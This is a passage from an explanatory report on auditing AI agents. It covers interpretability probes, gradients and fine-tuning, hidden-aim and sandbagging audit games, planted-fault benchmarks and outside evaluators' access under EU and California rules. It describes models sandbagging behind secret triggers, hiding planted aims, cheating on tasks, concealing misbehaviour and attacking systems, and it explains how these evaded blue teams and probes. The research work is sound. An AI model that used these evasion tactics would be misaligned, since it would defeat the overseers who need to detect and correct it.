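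A probe can also show that a model represents something without showing that the representation affects its behavior. Casper and colleagues suggested that if no classifier could identify a user's politics from a model's activations, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to them. The corresponding test for the account agent would look for the customer's complaint. But the agent has just read the complaint, so a probe would almost certainly find it, whether or not it affects what the agent does next.

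An investigator has to decide what a probe should look for before training it. Sparse autoencoders can suggest what to look for. They rewrite $h$, the list of activations at one point in the model, as a sum of features,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Researchers label each feature according to the texts that activate it. An investigator who saw a feature labelled "complaints" become active just before a deletion would have a lead, though the feature might be active only because the record contained a complaint.

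### Gradients and fine-tuning

A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, so it bears more directly on what drove a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with other tools on small models whose decision rules they had chosen. Each model received ten facts about a case, such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and answered yes or no using a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Some models had also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or with a false rule.

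An investigator, itself a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. The table gives the share it predicted correctly.

| What the investigator saw besides the decisions | Model gives no explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when prompted to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Scores from the best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
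| Sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradients added about four percentage points and sparse features added nothing.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $A$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given evidence, then

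$$A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The right-hand side measures how much the tool tells the investigator about the decision beyond what they could already have worked out. If they have already learned the rule from a truthful explanation, this amount is close to zero, however sophisticated the tool.

The researchers then checked what each tool was measuring. The gradient scores distinguished facts that were in the rule from facts that weren't, with an AUROC above 0.79. Scores from sparse features did no better than chance. Several tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, not which ones the model used. The models had two billion parameters and the rules were very simple, so the exact figures may not carry over to an agent. But real audits are likely to be harder, which makes the failures more worrying.

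An investigator can fine-tune the model on a few examples of a task and measure how much it improves. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. A trace can't show this, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the model couldn't do the task or was holding back.

### The search for planted aims

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the aim by inspecting active sparse features, among other techniques. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes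 that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The result therefore supports wider access but can't show how much of the advantage came from looking inside the model.

Access to training data alone can reveal behaviour that black-box tests miss. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. None of five black-box techniques detected it until the investigators knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best detection rate was 17%. A language model that read samples of the training data could identify the planted examples, although less precisely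 as they became rarer. The study didn't try internal tools, so it doesn't show whether they would have succeeded.

*AuditBench* compares tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

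| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

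The three best tools don't use the model's internal state. Tools that do raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, where researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the investigator slightly worse. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

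These results are less favourable to conversational testing than they may seem, because a chat window doesn't let a tester start the model's reply for it or have it continue plain text outside a conversation. The best comparison for such a tester is ordinary chat, at 35.5%, and even there the investigator could write the system prompt.

Internal tools still helped in some cases, such as finding a model's bias against laws that regulate AI. On one model, ordinary chat exposed this bias in one of 16 runs. Sparse features exposed it in eight, by directing the investigator to questions about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, exposed it in 14, and two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15.

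Some of the shortfall came from the investigator rather than the tools. With a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

### The sandbagging games

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had a red team of researchers prepare five models. Two would do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless decoys, two of which had odd habits. A separate blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

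In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. A verdict counted as correct if the team was at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that a harmless model was.

| Model | What it was | Confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
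|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is no better than guessing. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked genuine.

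The probes correctly showed raised deception scores for Cedar across many tests. The blue team didn't rely on them because the same kind of probe also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell those false alarms from real signals. On Oak, the probe's scores didn't rise even when the team instructed the model to sandbag, which at least showed that the probe wasn't working. Auditors need a way to check a probe's output, and in a real audit nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

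Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores sharply. The blue team ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking tasks, but the researchers later found that this would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it, because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on one science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it.

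Oak also had a trigger that no customer could have found. Oak performed well when the list of tools in its prompt was indented by two spaces and badly when it was indented by the usual four. A tester with only a chat window can't change that formatting.

Black-box methods had worked better in a practice game with simpler models. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The harder game resembles a developer's deliberate attempt to deceive auditors more than it resembles sandbagging that arises by accident. Its rules also favored internal tools by banning the red team from training its models to defeat them. With ten models and one blue team, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate general detection rates.

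### Planted faults and natural ones

Software engineers use a similar method called mutation testing. They plant small faults in a program, as Du and colleagues did in their study of ten open-source projects, and score a set of tests by the share it catches:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{planted faults detected}}{\text{faults planted}}$$

The success rates in *AuditBench* are mutation scores for auditing methods, meaning they measure how often each method finds a deliberately planted fault. Planting the faults solves the oracle problem, because the researchers know the right answer. But the scores predict performance on real faults only if the planted faults are similar to real ones.

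Szablewski and colleagues found that the way a habit is trained into a model strongly affects how easily tools that examine the model's internal state can detect it. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military. Detection rates varied widely, even though the training was adjusted so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. A more realistic method, which mixed the habit into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, usually produced habits that were among the hardest to detect. The best results also generally required comparison with a copy of the model without the habit, which an auditor of a real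 agent may not have.

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method. One internal tool, which translates activations into likely words, improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. Planted faults may therefore make some tools look better than they are and others worse.

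Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in medical models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only the answers, not the reasoning. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the bias appeared in a model's reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Internal tools helped find the racial bias, but altering activations to encourage honesty made a bias involving age harder to find. This suggests that the value of internal access depends on whether the model's written reasoning already reveals what drives its decisions.

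The censored Qwen3 models avoid part of this problem because no auditing researcher planted their false answers. But their developer trained them to censor certain topics, so the fault didn't arise by accident. No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried stopped all the false answers. Findings about false statements on history also may not help explain why an agent deletes a record.

How reassuring a clean audit seems depends on which planted faults were used to test the auditing method. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its account agent has a hidden aim, and its auditing method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of such aims, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 2.2%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools on the hardest group in *AuditBench*, the probability falls only to 3.9%. The company can't know which figure applies unless it knows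 which planted faults a real fault in its agent would resemble. *AuditBench* also doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models had planted faults.

### From a representation to an aim

Suppose the developer of the account agent examines the harmful run with every available tool. The written reasoning might include "the old record is a duplicate, so I'll remove it". That would be good evidence of a mix-up that neither the trace nor the database could have provided. It would not be conclusive, since the agent could have removed the record because of the complaint and left that out of its reasoning.

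If the reasoning doesn't show whether the complaint led to the deletion, the developer could suppress the model's representation of the complaint and repeat the run, much as researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests. If the agent then keeps the record in most repetitions, and equally large but unrelated changes don't have this effect, the complaint probably contributed to the deletion. The developer could often learn the same thing without internal access by removing the complaint from the record and rerunning the conversation. Internal access is more useful when the developer can't edit the suspected cause out of the input, as with the agent's own conclusion that nobody is watching.

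Proving that the complaint affected the agent's decision does not prove that the agent wanted complaints to disappear. The complaint might have mattered only because complaints are often about duplicate charges, which makes the mix-up more likely. An agent that wanted complaints to disappear might try the archive if the deletion tool rejected its call, and it might do the same for other customers. To check these predictions, the developer needs more runs, with tool traces and copies of the database.

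There is no accepted method for this last step, determining what a model is trying to achieve from its weights and activations. By contrast, a developer can check a suspected deletion against the database, and can check a claim about hidden ability by fine-tuning the model and measuring its score. Researchers can grade conclusions about a model's aims only on models whose aims they planted themselves, and even then they know what they trained, which may differ from what the model learned. For example, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to favour one politician. When they left out the training examples that taught it to refuse when the politician was someone else, the model also favoured some others from the same political group.

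## What access do outside evaluators get?

An agent's developer can collect every kind of evidence described so far, but it has an interest in a good result, so customers and regulators may want an outside opinion. Outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them or what the law requires it to show.

Anyone can test a released model through its API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests. The evaluator writes the system prompt, supplies the tools and receives every tool call, which is much more access than a chat window offers. But she is testing her own agent built on the model, not the one a company has deployed. Developers also often hide or summarise the model's written reasoning.

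Evaluators of open-weight models can also read activations and fine-tune the model without asking anyone. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and lists all its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. Open weights still don't give full access, because they don't reveal the training data or what happened when the developer used the model internally.

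### Four evaluations

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also provided the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not list access to the model's weights or activations, or the ability to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning was the method that helped most in the sandbagging games.

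METR tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. More access might not have helped, because METR could already read the model's reasoning but needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

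METR focused on capabilities rather than alignment, but it saw signs of misalignment, including concealed misbehaviour, in its own tests and in incidents that OpenAI shared. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the problems. If a later model shows far fewer problems, it may be better aligned or better at evading monitoring. According to METR, traditional testing before release cannot rule out evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

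The UK AI Security Institute tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not GPT-5's. They found no sabotage by any of the four models.

When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, and GPT-5 never did. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unaware, because it writes little when it calls tools, and any suspicion might have appeared only in the reasoning the researchers couldn't see.

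Souly and colleagues say they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and no route to harm other than research sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and the preliminary Opus 4.5 often refused the work, and these refusals give little evidence about how the models would have behaved if they had accepted.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model had often remarked on being tested. In its statement, quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

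Outsiders got unusually deep access during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises, where OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't query the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't find out how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

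The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for more access. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. That search could show whether training had rewarded the behaviour, which transcripts of the attack alone cannot.

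### Reviewing the developer's argument

An evaluator can also examine a developer's case for safety instead of testing the model again. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. In a later review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

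These reviews show that a company can share confidential material and still receive public criticism. But evaluators often have to rely on the developer's own answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", according to METR (2025). Such answers can be informative, but like an agent's report of its own work, they need to be checked against other evidence.

The terms of access also affect what evaluators can publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledges that the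 risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### What the rules require

Article 92 contains the main evaluation power in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts, and a provider that refuses access faces fines.

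The Act mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to everything available to the provider's own employees, and that the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits developers who follow it to use independent external evaluators for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but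 doesn't require them to use any.

| Rule | Who gets access | Access named beyond an ordinary interface | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Source code and "further appropriate technical means" | Whether that includes weights, reasoning or logs |
| Implementing regulation | The Commission and its experts | Weights, hosting infrastructure, and the power to inspect and modify the system's state | What the Commission will request in a given case |
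| Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer selects | Written reasoning, versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, activations and gradients | What counts as adequate or appropriate |
| California's Act | Nobody | None | Whether outsiders get any access at all |

The European rules cover providers of models, which leaves a gap for agents. If a subscription business builds the account agent on another company's model, the customer database and the log of deletions belong to the business. The Commission could ask the model's provider for the weights and the state of the systems it hosts, but Article 92 gives the Commission no obvious way to get the business's records.

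### Reasons for withholding access

Developers' strongest reason for keeping weights private is the risk of theft. Someone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely, and the developer can't take the copy back. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

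To protect unreleased models, METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its outputs (METR, 2026). These measures reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep a model's weights on the developer's computers, but it doesn't justify withholding reasoning or tool traces, which an evaluator can read without holding the weights.

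Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for withholding a model's reasoning, since a competitor could use the reasoning to learn how the developer trains its models or to train its own. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators read raw reasoning freely but limited their public report to thirty excerpts and required them to paraphrase the rest. This protected OpenAI's secrets with little harm to the investigation, though it left readers of the report with less evidence to check its conclusions.

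Real conversations contain customers' personal information. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to represent ordinary use. But government researchers may use a coding agent differently from other people.

Access also requires money and staff time. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI's staff had to assemble data and answer questions while their own investigation was still under way. A small developer could reasonably object to that expense for a routine evaluation.

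### Arrangements for deeper access

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises can read sensitive material without taking it away. The six days at OpenAI show that this is feasible, though two days would have been too short. Two longer exercises found new vulnerabilities, which developers would want to know about even if no rule required the access. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and in October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee.

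With secure remote analysis, the evaluator sends a program to the developer's computers, which run it alongside the model and return only the results both sides have agreed to share. The evaluator could test a probe or measure the effect of fine-tuning without receiving the weights. The access listed for GPT-5.6 Sol included nothing of this kind. METR's proposal to search training data for similar incidents could work the same way, with the program returning a count instead of the data. The evaluator would still have to trust that the program ran on the right model and data, and the developer would have to make sure repeated requests didn't gradually reveal its secrets.

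A developer can also disclose logs to an auditor who is legally bound to keep them confidential, which is partly how the Hugging Face investigation worked. The implementing regulation requires the Commission's experts to protect confidential information. Under a related arrangement, when a company faces a fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, sometimes only at the Commission's premises, but may not pass them on to the company.

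An auditor of the account agent would need little personal information. The business could replace customers' names with codes and provide the conversations, the database's log of deletions and the confirmations. But it shouldn't choose which conversations she sees. If it gives her a complete list of conversation numbers and she picks 300 at random, she can apply the rule of three to the whole list. If the business picks the 300, the same result is almost no evidence about the rest.

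### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

Even with deep access, an evaluator may test a different system from the one customers use, because developers often ask for tests before release, when the model is still changing. According to Longterm Wiki, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, which allowed more time for testing but also for later changes.

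Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. When it became unavailable, they used the released model for one comparison. The two versions had given very similar results on other measures of whether they could recognise a test. This is some evidence that the change of version mattered little for that ability, but not that the two would behave alike in every other respect.

The software around the model may also differ. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how Claude would act as a research assistant inside Anthropic, but they had no access to such a system, so they inspected the requests that the public version of Claude Code sends to Anthropic and built an imitation with a detailed system prompt and similar tools. On ordinary coding tasks, the best Claude model could distinguish the imitation's records from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The imitation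 was fairly realistic, but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that its prompts, permissions and monitoring matched those of the internal system.

These details can change the result, as the system prompts in the GAP benchmark did. METR notes that its prompts and task wording may have influenced how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can test the deployed system with its real safeguards, but sees the least of what happens inside it. Testing a version without safeguards reveals more about what the model might do if the safeguards failed, but its failure rate will differ from the one customers experience. Testing both versions is more informative than testing either alone, provided the report states which version produced each result.

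The implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to turn off logging that could track the Commission's access. This would make it harder for the provider to study the Commission's tests and prepare for them, but it doesn't prove that the Commission is testing the same model that other users get.

An evaluator can compare the tested system with the public one by sending both the same prompts. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 prompts to be fairly sure of finding a change that affects one prompt in 1,000, and many more if the responses vary from run to run. A clear difference would prove that the systems are not the same, but matching results could not rule out a difference.

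Deployers can make it much easier to compare the tested system with the deployed one by keeping a dated record of the model version, system prompt, tool definitions, permissions and safeguards. An auditor with server access could check that record against what is running. If the business later gave its account agent a new archive tool, the auditor could see from the record that earlier tests had not covered it.
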